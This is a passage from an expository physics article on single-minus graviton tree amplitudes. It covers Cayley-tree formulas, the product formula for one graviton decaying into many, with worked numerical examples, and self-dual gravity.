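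The formula uses Cayley trees, which have one point for each graviton and lines that connect all the points without forming loops. There are mᵐ⁻² Cayley trees on m points, so there are 3 on three points, 16 on four and 125 on five. The points represent particles, unlike in a Feynman diagram, where the lines do. Each line in a Cayley tree represents a factor that depends on the two particles it joins.

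Such trees were already known from MHV amplitudes. In 2009, Nguyen, Spradlin, Volovich and Wen wrote the graviton MHV amplitude as a sum over Cayley trees on the n − 2 plus gravitons. Apart from an overall factor, each line between gravitons a and b contributes

t_a t_b [ab]/⟨ab⟩,

where t_a is the product of the angle brackets of a with the two minus gravitons.

This sum is equal to a determinant by the matrix-tree theorem. Give each pair of points a weight w_ab. Make a matrix with −w_ab off the diagonal and the sum of all the weights at point a in the a-th diagonal entry, then delete one row and the matching column. The determinant of what remains is the sum over all trees of the product of the weights on their lines. For three points, deleting the third row and column gives

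(w₁₂ + w₁₃)(w₁₂ + w₂₃) − w₁₂² = w₁₂w₁₃ + w₁₂w₂₃ + w₁₃w₂₃,

with one term for each tree. Applied to the MHV sum, the theorem gives a determinant formula that Hodges found in 2012. The saving is large. Ten points have 100 million trees, but a computer needs only about a thousand operations for a determinant of that size.

### Why the trees solve the recursion

For generic momenta, the current is also a sum over Cayley trees:

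T_S = Σ over trees of ∏ over lines [uv]/⟨uv⟩.

This follows from an identity for the total momentum of S. Removing the line between u and v splits a tree into two parts, A containing u and B containing v. For any tree on S,

P_S² = Σ over lines of ⟨uv⟩[A,B].

For the tree 1–2–3, the right-hand side is ⟨12⟩[1,2+3] + ⟨23⟩[1+2,3]. The two terms with [13] combine, because ⟨12⟩ + ⟨23⟩ = z₁ − z₃ = ⟨13⟩, and the result is ⟨12⟩[12] + ⟨13⟩[13] + ⟨23⟩[23], as it should be. In a larger tree, the coefficient of each [ij] is the sum of the differences in z along the path from i to j, which is z_i − z_j.

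We now multiply one tree's term in T_S by P_S², written as this sum. In the part from the line uv, ⟨uv⟩ cancels the line's denominator and leaves [uv][A,B] times the terms for a tree on A and a tree on B. Many trees on S split into the same two trees, one for each choice of u in A and v in B. Adding [uv] over these choices gives another factor of [A,B], so P_S² T_S is the sum of [A,B]² T_A T_B, which is the recursion.

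### The contact term

Keeping the iε changes the factor for a line to [uv]/(⟨uv⟩ + iε sg[uv]). The cancellation is no longer exact, because the outer propagator 1/(P_S² + iε) has its own iε.

A one-variable version shows what can go wrong. Let z = ⟨uv⟩ and c = [A,B]. The line has the factor 1/(z + iε sg[uv]), while the outer propagator supplies c/(cz + iε) = 1/(z + iε sg c). These are equal if c and [uv] have the same sign, and otherwise differ by the delta-function term −i sg[uv] δ(z). Multiplying this term by the line's numerator [uv] gives −i|[uv]|δ(z), since [uv] sg[uv] = |[uv]|.

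As in the four-graviton calculation, give a line the sign + if [A,B] and [uv] have the same sign, and − if they don't. When a tree has several lines, the spike survives only if all of them are −. Guevara and colleagues obtain this from the identity for products of propagators that they proved for gluons. The corrected recursion is

T_S − δ_S V_S = 1/(P_S² + iε) · Σ [A,B]² T_A T_B,

where δ_S contains the δ-functions that set all the z's in S equal, along with a power of i. The coefficient is

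V_S = Σ over trees of ∏ over lines |[uv]| Θ(−[A,B]/[uv]).

The step function Θ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, so V adds up the trees in which every line is −. Physically, δ_S V_S is a contact term. It acts like a vertex where all the gravitons in S meet, and it is present only when they share the same z. Two gravitons have no contact term, because their tree has one line and for that line [A,B] is [uv] itself.

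### Clusters and preamplitudes

For three gravitons, the corrected recursion gives F₁₂₃ = T₁₂₃ − δ₁₂₃V₁₂₃. The current thus has a part made of trees and a spike of strength −V₁₂₃ at the momenta where the three gravitons have the same z. Guevara and colleagues call this strength the preamplitude M̄_S.

In a larger current, gravitons with a common z again act as one particle, so the current of S is a sum over all ways to divide S into clusters. Each cluster contributes its preamplitude and δ-functions, and Cayley trees connect the clusters. Substituting this into the Berends–Giele recursion determines the preamplitudes. A single graviton has M̄ = 1, a pair has M̄ = 0, and for larger sets

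M̄_S = −Σ V(S₁, …, S_m) M̄_{S₁} ⋯ M̄_{S_m},

where the sum runs over all ways to divide S into three or more clusters. V is the same function as before, with each cluster treated as one particle.

To get the amplitude, one multiplies the current by p_n² and puts leg n on shell. This brings in a second vertex, V̄, which adds up the trees in which every line is +. It would be the contact term if the outer propagator had −iε instead of +iε, since that reverses the sign test. The difference between 1/(x + iε) and 1/(x − iε) is −iδ(x), which for x = p_n² is just the δ-function that puts leg n on shell. The amplitude therefore contains the difference between the two vertices:

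M₁…ₙ = Σ (V̄ − V)(S₁, …, S_m) M̄_{S₁} ⋯ M̄_{S_m}.

The sum runs over all ways to divide the n − 1 plus gravitons into two or more clusters. A single cluster contributes nothing because its spike is at p_n² = 0, so multiplying by p_n² removes it.

### The algorithm

A program needs only the arrows λ̃₁, …, λ̃ₙ, which must add up to zero.

1. For each set of plus gravitons, add up the arrows. The square bracket of any two sets is then the bracket of their summed arrows.
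2. Write a function that takes a list of m arrows and returns V and V̄. It goes through all mᵐ⁻² Cayley trees, finds the sign of each line, and adds the product of the |[uv]| to V if all the lines are − and to V̄ if they are all +. It ignores trees with mixed signs.
3. Set M̄ to 1 for single gravitons and 0 for pairs, then compute it for sets of three, four and so on up to n − 2.
4. Add up (V̄ − V) times the preamplitudes over all divisions of the plus gravitons into at least two clusters.

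For three gravitons, the only division separates graviton 1 from graviton 2. Their tree has one line, which is +, so V̄ = |[12]|, V = 0 and M₁₂₃ = |[12]|. If some [A,B] in a sign test is exactly zero, the momenta lie on a boundary where the formula may change, and the program should move them slightly.

### Four gravitons

The three plus gravitons can be divided into three single gravitons, a pair and a single graviton, or one cluster of all three, so M₁₂₃₄ = V̄ − V. In the decay example, the brackets are [12] = −1, [13] = −5 and [23] = −4.

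| Tree | [A,B] for each line | Signs | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2–3 | [1,2+3] = −6, [1+2,3] = −9 | +, + | 4 to V̄ |
| 1–3–2 | [1,2+3] = −6, [2,1+3] = −3 | +, + | 20 to V̄ |
| 2–1–3 | [1+3,2] = 3, [1+2,3] = −9 | −, + | nothing |

So V̄ = 24, V = 0 and M₁₂₃₄ = 24, in agreement with the direct calculation.

The example with two ingoing and two outgoing gravitons has [12] = −3, [13] = 1 and [23] = −2. The trees that contributed 6 and −2 earlier now add 6 to V̄ and 2 to V. Gravitons 1, 2 and 3 therefore have a nonzero preamplitude, M̄₁₂₃ = −2, but it matters only when there are more gravitons.

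### Five gravitons

Four plus gravitons can be divided into clusters in 15 ways. Nine of these contribute nothing because they contain a pair, and the single cluster of four also contributes nothing. The remaining five are the division into four single gravitons and the four divisions into a cluster of three and a single graviton.

For gravitons 2, 3 and 4 in a cluster, the preamplitude is −V₂₃₄. The two-particle vertex that joins the cluster to graviton 1 is |[1,2+3+4]|, which by momentum conservation is |[15]|. Altogether,

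M₁₂₃₄₅ = (V̄ − V)₁₂₃₄ − |[15]|V₂₃₄ − |[25]|V₁₃₄ − |[35]|V₁₂₄ − |[45]|V₁₂₃.

V̄₁₂₃₄ and V₁₂₃₄ each have 16 trees, and the other four vertices have three each. This gives the 44 terms that Guevara and colleagues report.

For a numerical case, keep the arrows (1, 0), (1, 3) and (−1, −1) from the four-graviton example and add λ̃₄ = (2, −1) and λ̃₅ = (−3, −1). The remaining brackets are [14] = 1, [24] = 7, [34] = −3, [15] = 1, [25] = −8, [35] = 2 and [45] = 5. The algorithm then gives:

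| Clusters | Contribution |
|---|---|
| All four single | V̄ − V = 96 − 12 = 84 |
| {2, 3, 4} and 1 | −1 · 6 = −6 |
| {1, 3, 4} and 2 | −8 · 0 = 0 |
| {1, 2, 4} and 3 | −2 · 0 = 0 |
| {1, 2, 3} and 4 | −5 · 2 = −10 |
| Sum | 68 |

The stripped amplitude is symmetric in all the gravitons, so the answer should not depend on which one is leg n. If we use graviton 2 instead and build the trees from gravitons 1, 3, 4 and 5, all the V's vanish and V̄ alone gives 68. The two calculations have no nonzero terms in common except by numerical coincidence, which illustrates how hard it is to see the symmetry in the recursion.

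### The explicit form

Substituting the preamplitudes into one another until none are left gives a formula without recursion:

M₁…ₙ = Σ over τ of (V̄ − V)_root · ∏ over other vertices (−V).

Here τ is a branching diagram that starts at a root and ends in n − 1 leaves, one for each plus graviton. The root has at least two branches and every other vertex has at least three. The arguments of each V are the summed arrows of the gravitons on its branches. For four gravitons there is one such diagram, with all three leaves attached to the root. For five gravitons there are five, which match the five terms above.

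Guevara and colleagues call these diagrams Feynman trees, but ordinary Feynman diagrams have propagators, and here every vertex is a finite number. Each vertex also contains its own sum over Cayley trees, so the number of terms grows quickly. Extending the count that gave 44 terms produces the following totals:

| Gravitons | Cubic Feynman diagrams | Terms in the expanded formula |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 6 |
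| 5 | 15 | 44 |
| 6 | 105 | 510 |
| 7 | 945 | 7,332 |

The number of terms grows faster than any exponential, although the graviton paper describes the growth as exponential. The largest vertex alone has (n − 1)ⁿ⁻³ trees. The formula also has more terms than there are Feynman diagrams, but each term is an ordinary number, whereas the diagrams are singular. Many of the terms vanish. In the five-graviton example, only eight of the 44 are nonzero.

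As long as the momenta vary without changing the outcome of any sign test or the sign of any bracket, the amplitude is a single polynomial of degree n − 2 in the square brackets. A region with one such polynomial is called a chamber, and its boundaries are called walls. Based on the tests, there could be a wall wherever [A,B] = 0, where A and B are any two separate sets of gravitons. But *Single-Minus Graviton Amplitudes from Matrix Theory* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter list, which includes only walls where A and B together contain all the gravitons except one. In the five-graviton formula, [2,3+4] leaves out two gravitons, so by that condition its sign can change individual terms but not the total.

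### Why there is no determinant

The matrix-tree theorem requires each pair of points to have a fixed weight, given by a single matrix entry, but the weight of a line in V or V̄ depends on the rest of the tree. In the decay example, the line between gravitons 1 and 2 is + in the tree 1–2–3 and − in the tree 2–1–3. The sign changes because removing the line separates graviton 1 from the other two in the first tree, but separates graviton 2 from the other two in the second.

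In a footnote, Guevara and colleagues say that this "precludes the existence of a simple Hodges formula". The argument rules out a direct use of the matrix-tree theorem, but it does not show that the sum has no short form. The four-graviton sum has the same kind of sign tests, yet it reduces to half the sum of three products. The paper leaves any simplification of the general formula to future work.

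### Later work on a shorter formula

As of December 2026, no comparably simple formula is known for arbitrary half-collinear momenta, although later papers give other ways to write the amplitude.

Guevara and colleagues turned it into a counting problem in their matrix-theory paper. They place the gravitons in M-theory, an eleven-dimensional theory related to string theory, and make two directions of space and time periodic. The two components of each arrow are then whole numbers in suitable units and become the two charges of a string. The strings join into a web, and the stripped amplitude is an index, a count of the web's bound states with some counted negatively. The tree algorithm always gives a whole number when the arrows have whole-number components, as it should if the amplitude is such a count.

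Guevara and colleagues evaluate the index by moving the ends of the web until one string splits off from the rest. Each split contributes a factor equal to the bracket of the two pieces, and the calculation continues with a smaller web. But in general, a connected web can exist on both sides of a split, and multiplying the brackets then gives the wrong answer. They computed the index explicitly only for one graviton decaying into the others in a particular arrangement, where the tree formula was already known to simplify. Their argument for equating the index with the amplitude doesn't depend on the arrangement, and they expect the two to agree everywhere, but they left the explicit checks to future work.

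Another way is to build graviton amplitudes from gluon amplitudes. The gravity recursion contains [A,B]² where the gluon recursion contains [A,B], and *Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories* uses the extra brackets as numerical coefficients. For four gravitons this gives

M₁₂₃₄ = [12][34] A₁₂₃₄ + [13][24] A₁₃₂₄,

where the A's are stripped gluon amplitudes for the two cyclic orders. In the decay example, A₁₂₃₄ = 1 and A₁₃₂₄ = −1, so the sum is 9 · 1 + (−15) · (−1) = 24. For n gravitons there are (n − 2)! orders, which is 120 for seven gravitons. This is far fewer than 7,332 terms, but each gluon amplitude is itself a sum over trees.

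That last sum now has an alternative. The arrows of the gluons, laid end to end in their cyclic order, form a closed polygon that may cross itself. *Gluons and Knots* (Guevara, 2026) showed that the stripped gluon amplitude stays constant as the polygon changes shape, except when the polygon passes through certain degenerate shapes, such as one with a corner lying on another edge. At many of the walls in the gluon tree formula, individual terms jump but the amplitude doesn't, so those walls are spurious.

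He then turned the polygon into a knot by choosing which strand passes over the other at each crossing. The new formula is a sum over ways of cutting the polygon at its crossings into pieces that each turn only left or only right. Each piece contributes one coefficient of its HOMFLY-PT polynomial, a standard algebraic expression used to tell knots apart.

For some polygons, only one term remains. A regular star with 2r + 1 edges that winds around its centre r times has an amplitude of (−1)ʳ times the r-th Catalan number (1, 2, 5, 14, ...). For example, a five-pointed star gives 2. The tree formula gives the same values but requires summing many terms.

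The knot formula doesn't apply directly to gravitons, because they have no cyclic order and so no single polygon. Using it for each gluon amplitude in the sum over orders would remove the trees from the graviton formula, but the number of orders would still grow factorially with the number of gravitons.

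## The product formula for one graviton decaying into many

The general formula for seven gravitons has 7,332 terms. Guevara and colleagues found a large class of momenta for which the n-graviton formula reduces to a product of n − 2 simple factors, or five factors for seven gravitons. In this class, one ingoing graviton decays into all the others.

### The decay region

Let ω_n be negative and all the other ω's positive, so that leg n is ingoing and the rest are outgoing. Momentum conservation then fixes leg n:

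ω_n = −(ω₁ + … + ω_{n−1}),  z̃_n = (ω₁z̃₁ + … + ω_{n−1}z̃_{n−1}) / (ω₁ + … + ω_{n−1}).

If we picture the outgoing gravitons as masses ω_a at positions z̃_a along a line, z̃_n is their centre of mass, so some of them must lie below z̃_n and some above it.

The decay region has one further condition, which is that exactly one outgoing graviton lies above z̃_n. We label this outlier n − 1, so that

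z̃_j < z̃_n < z̃_{n−1} for j = 1, …, n − 2.

The same holds for a single outlier below z̃_n. Changing the sign of every z̃ flips the sign of every square bracket, and the amplitude depends only on the brackets' sizes and relative signs.

In the four-graviton decay example, with ω = (1, 1, 1, −3) and z̃ = (0, 1, 5, 2), graviton 3 is the outlier. With three outgoing gravitons, one is always alone on its side of the centre of mass, unless one lies exactly at the centre of mass. The outlier condition therefore starts to exclude configurations only at five gravitons.

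As the "two in, two out" example showed, "ingoing" has no frame-independent meaning in Klein space. Guevara and colleagues therefore require only that some frame exists in which ω_n is negative and the other ω's are positive. In the gluon paper, they state the same condition geometrically, requiring that some straight line through the origin separate the ingoing particle's arrow from all the others. Lorentz transformations move the line along with the arrows, so whether such a line exists does not depend on the frame. The outlier condition is also frame-independent, since it requires [n, n−1] to be positive and every other [nj] to be negative.

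With four gravitons in general directions, we can always find a line through the origin that separates one arrow from the other three. The arrows add up to zero, so every line through the origin has at least one arrow on each side. If a line has two on each side, we can turn it until it passes one arrow, which gives the one-and-three split. The stripped amplitude is symmetric in all the gravitons, so we can call the lone one leg n. So the earlier "two in, two out" example is a decay of graviton 2 in another frame.

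This no longer works for five gravitons. If five equally long arrows point in evenly spaced directions, every line has two on one side and three on the other, so the process they represent is not a decay in any frame.

### The formula

In the decay region, the stripped amplitude is

M₁…ₙ = S₁ S₂ ⋯ S_{n−2},  S_a = ½ Σ_j |[aj]|,

where j runs over all the other gravitons, including leg n. The outlier and the ingoing graviton have no factor of their own. S_a is the soft factor that appeared earlier when graviton a had very little energy. A soft factor normally gives only the low-energy limit of an amplitude, but the product is exact for all energies in the decay region.

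Since the arrows add up to zero, the brackets [aj] for a fixed a also add up to zero. The positive ones therefore have the same total size as the negative ones, and S_a is the sum of the positive ones alone. Restoring the δ-functions gives

ℳₙ = i²⁻ⁿ · ∏ₐ ( Σ_{[aj]>0} [aj] ) · ∏_b δ(⟨bn⟩) · δ²(Σλ̃_i),

with a running from 1 to n − 2 and b from 1 to n − 1.

In the four-graviton example, S₁ = ½(1 + 5 + 6) = 6 and S₂ = ½(1 + 4 + 3) = 4. Their product is 24, which matches the value from the three Feynman diagrams. In the "two in, two out" example, graviton 2 decays and graviton 1 is the outlier. The other two soft factors are both 2, and their product is 4, which also matches the earlier result.

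If we number the gravitons below z̃_n in order of increasing z̃, each factor becomes

S_a = [a+1, a] + [a+2, a] + … + [n−1, a],

which contains only the outgoing gravitons above a. For ten gravitons, the amplitude is then a product of eight factors containing 36 brackets in total.

Guevara and colleagues derived this product in two ways. One derivation uses a symmetry and some assumptions about where the amplitude is smooth. The other starts from the general tree formula and does not require those assumptions.

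### No tree of outgoing gravitons has only − lines

A line uv is + if [A,B] and [uv] have the same sign. V is the sum of the trees with only − lines, and V̄ is the sum of those with only + lines. If all the gravitons in the trees are outgoing, V is zero.

To see this, take the earlier identity for the total momentum of a tree, which holds for any values of z, and replace z with z̃:

Σ over lines of (z̃_u − z̃_v)[A,B] = Σ over pairs of (z̃_i − z̃_j)[ij] = Σ over pairs of ω_i ω_j (z̃_i − z̃_j)².

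The last expression is positive because all the ω's are positive. It is the energy-weighted variance of the z̃'s times the square of the total energy. So at least one line has (z̃_u − z̃_v)[A,B] > 0. For outgoing gravitons, [uv] has the same sign as z̃_u − z̃_v, so this line is +, and the tree does not contribute to V.

For example, in the tree 2–1–3 of the four-graviton decay, the line between 1 and 2 contributes −3 to the first sum and the line between 1 and 3 contributes 45. The total is 42, which equals 1² + 5² + 4². The tree has one − line and one + line.

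A cluster of outgoing gravitons also has a positive total ω, and its z̃ is the centre of mass of its members. So the argument also applies to trees that connect clusters.

### The recursion reduces to one term

Each term in the preamplitude of three or more gravitons contains a V for a set of outgoing clusters. Each such V is zero, so these preamplitudes vanish. The preamplitude of a pair is zero in any case. Only the division of the outgoing gravitons into single gravitons still contributes, and it gives V̄ − V. Since V is zero, M equals V̄.

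Momentum conservation simplifies the sign test. The arrows of A, B and leg n add up to zero, so [A,B] = [n,A], and

M₁…ₙ = Σ over trees of ∏ over lines |[uv]| Θ([n,A]/[uv]).

We have not yet used the outlier condition, so this formula holds for every decay of one graviton into the others. In the centre-of-mass picture, let u be the lower end of a line. The sign test makes the line + if the part of the tree attached to u has its centre of mass below z̃_n, and − if that centre of mass is above z̃_n.

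This also explains why all the V's vanished in the earlier five-graviton example when we built the trees from gravitons 1, 3, 4 and 5. In a suitable frame, those four are outgoing and graviton 2 is ingoing.

### Increasing trees

Now suppose that only graviton n − 1 lies above z̃_n. Any group of outgoing gravitons without graviton n − 1 then has its centre of mass below z̃_n, so the remaining outgoing gravitons must have theirs above z̃_n to balance it. A line is therefore + exactly when its lower end is in the part without graviton n − 1. In a tree whose lines are all +, z̃ increases at every step along the path from any graviton to graviton n − 1. Guevara and colleagues call these increasing trees.

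In an increasing tree, each graviton except the outlier has exactly one line going up, which is the first step on its path to the outlier. Its other lines lead to lower gravitons whose paths pass through it. We can choose the upward line independently for each graviton, and every set of choices gives a tree, because a path that only goes up cannot form a loop and must end at the outlier.

The sum over increasing trees is therefore a product of separate sums. Graviton 1 contributes |[12]| + |[13]| + … + |[1,n−1]|, graviton 2 contributes |[23]| + … + |[2,n−1]|, and so on. These sums are the soft factors, which proves the formula for one ordering of the gravitons below z̃_n. Relabelling the gravitons gives the result for every other ordering.

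There are (n − 2)! increasing trees, which is 6 of the 16 Cayley trees for five gravitons and 120 of the 1,296 for seven.

### The directed matrix-tree theorem

Guevara and colleagues use a determinant for the last step. In *Graphs, determinants and gravity amplitudes* (2012), Feng and He used the matrix-tree theorem to connect the tree and determinant formulas for MHV amplitudes, where each pair of points has a single weight. In the directed version of the theorem, the weight w_ij of an arrow from i to j can differ from the weight w_ji of the reverse arrow. We pick one point as the root and keep only trees in which all the arrows lead towards it.

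The determinant that sums over these trees is built as before, with −w_ij in row i and column j. But the i-th diagonal entry is now the sum of the weights of only the arrows leaving i, and the deleted row and column must be the root's. *Arborescences of Random Covering Graphs* (2024) uses these conventions, and *Bernoulli Factories for Flow-Based Polytopes* (2022) credits the weighted theorem to Tutte, who published it in 1948.

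With three points and point 3 as the root, the determinant is

(w₁₂ + w₁₃)(w₂₁ + w₂₃) − w₁₂w₂₁ = w₁₂w₂₃ + w₁₃w₂₁ + w₁₃w₂₃.

The term w₁₂w₂₁ cancels, as it should, because its arrows run from 1 to 2 and back and never reach the root. The other three terms correspond to the three trees.

In the decay region, arrows point only from lower to higher z̃. We take the outlier as the root and set w_ij = |[ij]| for i < j and w_ij = 0 for i > j. For five gravitons, this gives the following matrix.

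| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | [21] + [31] + [41] | [12] | [13] |
| Row 2 | 0 | [32] + [42] | [23] |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | [43] |

The entries below the diagonal are zero because no arrow points down. The matrix is therefore triangular, and its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries, S₁, S₂ and S₃. If we set every weight to one, the determinant counts the trees, as in the version of the theorem in *An introduction to graph theory* (2023). The diagonal entries are then n − 2, n − 3, …, 1, and their product is again (n − 2)!.

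### Five gravitons with one outlier

Let the four outgoing gravitons have ω = 1 and z̃ = (0, 2, 3, 11). Then ω₅ = −4 and z̃₅ = 4, so graviton 4 is the outlier. The matrix becomes

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 16 | −2 | −3 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 10 | −1 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

and the amplitude is 16 × 10 × 8 = 1280. Graviton 1 can connect upward with weight 2, 3 or 11, graviton 2 with weight 1 or 9, and graviton 3 only with weight 8. Expanding (2 + 3 + 11)(1 + 9) · 8 gives the six increasing trees. The largest, in which all three gravitons connect directly to the outlier, contributes 11 × 9 × 8 = 792.

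### Five gravitons with two on each side

If we change the z̃'s to (0, 1, 4, 7) and keep ω = 1, then z̃₅ = 3. Two outgoing gravitons now lie on each side. This is still a decay, so M is still the sum over trees whose lines are all +, but these are no longer just the increasing trees. Eight of the 16 trees survive:

| Lines in the tree | Product of brackets |
|---|---|
| 1–2, 2–3, 2–4 | 1 · 3 · 6 = 18 |
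| 1–3, 2–3, 3–4 | 4 · 3 · 3 = 36 |
| 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 | 1 · 3 · 3 = 9 |
| 1–3, 3–4, 2–4 | 4 · 3 · 6 = 72 |
| 1–4, 2–4, 2–3 | 7 · 6 · 3 = 126 |
| 1–4, 3–4, 2–3 | 7 · 3 · 3 = 63 |
| 1–3, 1–4, 2–4 | 4 · 7 · 6 = 168 |
| 1–2, 1–3, 2–4 | 1 · 4 · 6 = 24 |
| Sum | 516 |

The soft factors of the five gravitons are 12, 9, 7, 16 and 20. Multiplying the first three, as if graviton 4 were the only outlier, would give 756, not 516. No other three soft factors multiply to 516 either, because 516 is 12 × 43, and the prime number 43 divides none of them.

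The determinant fails because the sign of a line again depends on the rest of the tree. In the tree with lines 1–3, 1–4 and 2–4, removing the line 1–3 leaves gravitons 1, 2 and 4 connected. The centre of mass of these three is 8/3, which is below 3, so the line is +. In the tree with lines 1–3, 1–4 and 2–3, removing the same line leaves graviton 1 connected only to graviton 4. The centre of mass of these two is 3.5, so the line is −. This cannot happen with a single outlier, because it does not matter which of the other gravitons are in each part.

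Gluon decays do not need an outlier. For a fixed cyclic order 1, 2, …, n, only one tree contributes, the chain that joins neighbouring outgoing gluons. In the gluon paper, Guevara and colleagues obtained one factor for each line of the chain. With leg n as the ingoing gluon, the factors are

½( sg[m, m+1] + sg[n, 1+2+…+m] ),  m = 1, …, n − 2.

Each factor is −1, 0 or 1. In the four-gluon decay with z̃ = (0, 1, 5, 2), both factors are −1, and the amplitude is 1, as before. A single chain always gives a product, but for gravitons we sum over many trees, and the sum factorizes only in special cases.

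### Where the slope jumps

The absolute values in the soft factors divide the decay region into chambers. The function |x| is continuous, but its slope jumps from −1 to +1 at x = 0, so its second derivative has a δ-function there. The graviton paper states in its introduction that the first derivative has a δ-function where [ij] = 0, but it should be the second derivative. In the matrix-theory paper, Guevara and colleagues correctly describe the first derivative as possibly discontinuous.

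We can see the jump by moving gravitons 2 and 3 past each other in the example with one outlier. Let z̃ = (0, 2.5 − s/2, 2.5 + s/2, 11), which leaves z̃₅ at 4. At s = 1 this is the earlier example, and at s = 0 the bracket [23] vanishes. S₁ stays at 16, while

S₂ = 8.5 + s + ½|s|,  S₃ = 8.5 − s + ½|s|.

Multiplying the three factors gives

M = 1156 + 136|s| − 12s².

So the amplitude is 1156 at the wall, and its slope jumps from −136 to 136. The jump of 272 equals the four-graviton amplitude we get by replacing gravitons 2 and 3 with a single graviton that has ω = 2 and z̃ = 2.5, for which the product is 16 × 17.

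The same is true whenever two gravitons a and b below z̃_n pass each other. The terms with |[ab]| in S_a S_b add up to ½|[ab]| times the soft factor of the merged graviton. The other soft factors depend on a and b only through the sum of their arrows. M is therefore ½|[ab]| times the smaller amplitude in which the merged graviton replaces a and b, plus smooth terms.

These are the only walls inside the decay region. The general tree formula also has sign tests such as [2,1+3], which changes sign in our example when z̃₂ passes the centre of mass of gravitons 1 and 3, but this test appears only in V₁₂₃, which is zero on both sides. The only signs that affect M in a decay are those of [uv] for two outgoing gravitons and of [n,A] for a group A. With one outlier, [n,A] cannot vanish for any group that leaves out at least one outgoing graviton. The region therefore has (n − 2)! chambers, one for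 each ordering of the gravitons below z̃_n, and M is a polynomial in each.

With two gravitons on each side, [n,A] can vanish. Take z̃ = (0, 1, 5 − s, 6 + s), so that s = 1 gives the example with M = 516. At s = 0, the pairs {1,4} and {2,3} each have their centre of mass at 3, which is z̃₅. The surviving trees change there, even though no two gravitons coincide. For positive s, the two pairs can be joined by the line 2–4 or 3–4, and for negative s by the line 1–2 or 1–3.

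At s = 0 both sets of trees contribute 144, so the amplitude is 388 from either side, but its slope jumps from 76 to 172. This difference of 96 comes from the sign test that changes. The bracket [1+4,2+3] equals 4s, and the two sets of trees differ by this bracket times 24, the value of |[14]| · |[23]|.

### String webs and plane waves

Guevara and colleagues computed the string-web index in the matrix-theory paper, and it equals the same product because each string a that splits off contributes the factor S_a in suitable units. In the four-graviton decay, string 2 splits off first and contributes [32] = 4. String 1 then splits from the combined string 2 + 3 and contributes [21] + [31] = 6, so the index is 4 × 6 = 24.

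They also found a special case with a direct physical picture, at the edge of the decay region. Let the first n − 2 gravitons have arrows (0, q_a), and let graviton n − 1 have the arrow (p, 0), with p positive. The first n − 2 arrows are parallel, so all the brackets between them vanish. Each soft factor keeps only the bracket with graviton n − 1, and the product becomes

M₁…ₙ = pⁿ⁻² |q₁ q₂ ⋯ q_{n−2}|.

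The n − 2 parallel gravitons form a gravitational plane wave, and the amplitude describes another graviton crossing it. Guevara and colleagues calculated the amplitude by following the graviton along its path and including the effect of each part of the wave once. The wave depends on only one of the two complex-conjugate coordinates transverse to the path, so the separate interactions don't influence each other and the result is a product.

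Each interaction can occur at any time along the path. Integrating over that time gives p q_a² δ(p_{a+}), where p_{a+} is the momentum component that must vanish for graviton a to be half-collinear with the others. Since |q_a| δ(p_{a+}) = δ(⟨an⟩), the result is the soft factor of graviton a, p|q_a|, times one of the collinear δ-functions. The calculation does not use Cayley trees or the recursion.

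## Self-dual gravity and the infinite symmetry behind the amplitudes

The single-minus tree amplitudes belong to self-dual gravity, a simpler theory contained in general relativity. Physicists can solve its classical equations exactly, and the infinite-dimensional symmetry algebra Lw_{1+∞} acts on the solutions. In the graviton paper, Guevara and colleagues use this symmetry to derive the product formula for decays. They also present the nonzero amplitudes as the answer to a puzzle about why self-dual gravity has so many classical solutions when its tree amplitudes seemed far too simple.

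### One field equation and one interaction

The Riemann tensor R_{μνρσ} describes the curvature of spacetime. Its first two indices pick out a plane, and in four dimensions every plane has a complementary plane. In a self-dual spacetime, the curvatures for the two planes are equal up to a factor of i:

R_{μνρσ} = (i/2) ε_{μν}^{αβ} R_{αβρσ}.

The antisymmetric symbol ε exchanges the two planes. Miller shows that any metric with this property also solves Einstein's equation in empty space. Such a metric contains only plus-helicity gravitational waves. Because of the factor of i, the only real solution in Minkowski space is flat. In Klein space the i is absent, so real curved solutions exist.

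Plebański proved that, in suitable coordinates, a single function φ determines the whole metric of a self-dual spacetime. It obeys

□φ = (κ/2) {∂_u φ, ∂_w φ}.

Here □ is the wave operator, u and w are two of the four coordinates, and {f, g} = ∂_u f ∂_w g − ∂_w f ∂_u g is the Poisson bracket. Without the right-hand side, the equation would describe waves that pass through each other unchanged. For a single plane wave the bracket is zero, so the wave is an exact solution however strong it is.

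To get an action for this equation, one multiplies it by another field φ̄ and integrates over spacetime:

S = −∫ φ̄ (□φ − (κ/2){∂_u φ, ∂_w φ}) d⁴x.

The field φ describes plus gravitons and φ̄ describes minus gravitons. The only interaction joins two plus gravitons and one minus, which is also the only vertex a single-minus tree in general relativity can contain. Self-dual gravity and general relativity therefore have the same single-minus trees. Since φ̄ appears only once in each term, a minus graviton moves through the spacetime that the plus gravitons create but has no effect on it.

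The single vertex also limits the number of loops. In a diagram with V vertices and I internal lines, each vertex has one minus leg, and each internal line joins a minus leg to a plus leg, so V − I minus legs are external. The number of loops is L = I − V + 1, so the number of external minus legs is 1 − L. A tree has one and a one-loop diagram has none. A diagram with two or more loops would need a negative number, which is impossible, so self-dual gravity is exact at one loop.

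This makes the theory finite. In pure general relativity, the only possible one-loop infinity multiplies the Gauss–Bonnet term, a combination of squared curvatures that does not affect graviton scattering in four dimensions, as *Two-Loop n-Point Identical Helicity Amplitude for Gravity* explains. The first infinity that does affect scattering appears at two loops, and self-dual gravity has no two-loop diagrams.

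Self-dual gravity is not unitary, meaning that its probabilities do not add up to one. Miller traces this to a Hamiltonian that is not self-adjoint. The theory also has no amplitudes beyond one loop, which is another sign that it is not unitary, because in a unitary theory nonzero one-loop amplitudes would lead to contributions at higher orders. Self-dual gravity is therefore a model for studying quantum gravity and could not replace general relativity.

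### Penrose's construction

In 1976, Roger Penrose found a geometric way to construct the solutions. In flat space, each spacetime point x corresponds to the straight line μ + xλ = 0 in twistor space. Penrose cut twistor space into two overlapping pieces and glued them back together with the points in the overlap slightly displaced. The displacement leaves λ unchanged and moves the two components of μ without changing areas in the μ-plane.

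The old straight lines no longer match across the overlap, but a four-parameter family of curves does. Each curve defines one point of a new spacetime, and two points lie on a common light ray if their curves meet. The resulting metric is always self-dual. Choosing how to glue the pieces therefore replaces solving a nonlinear differential equation.

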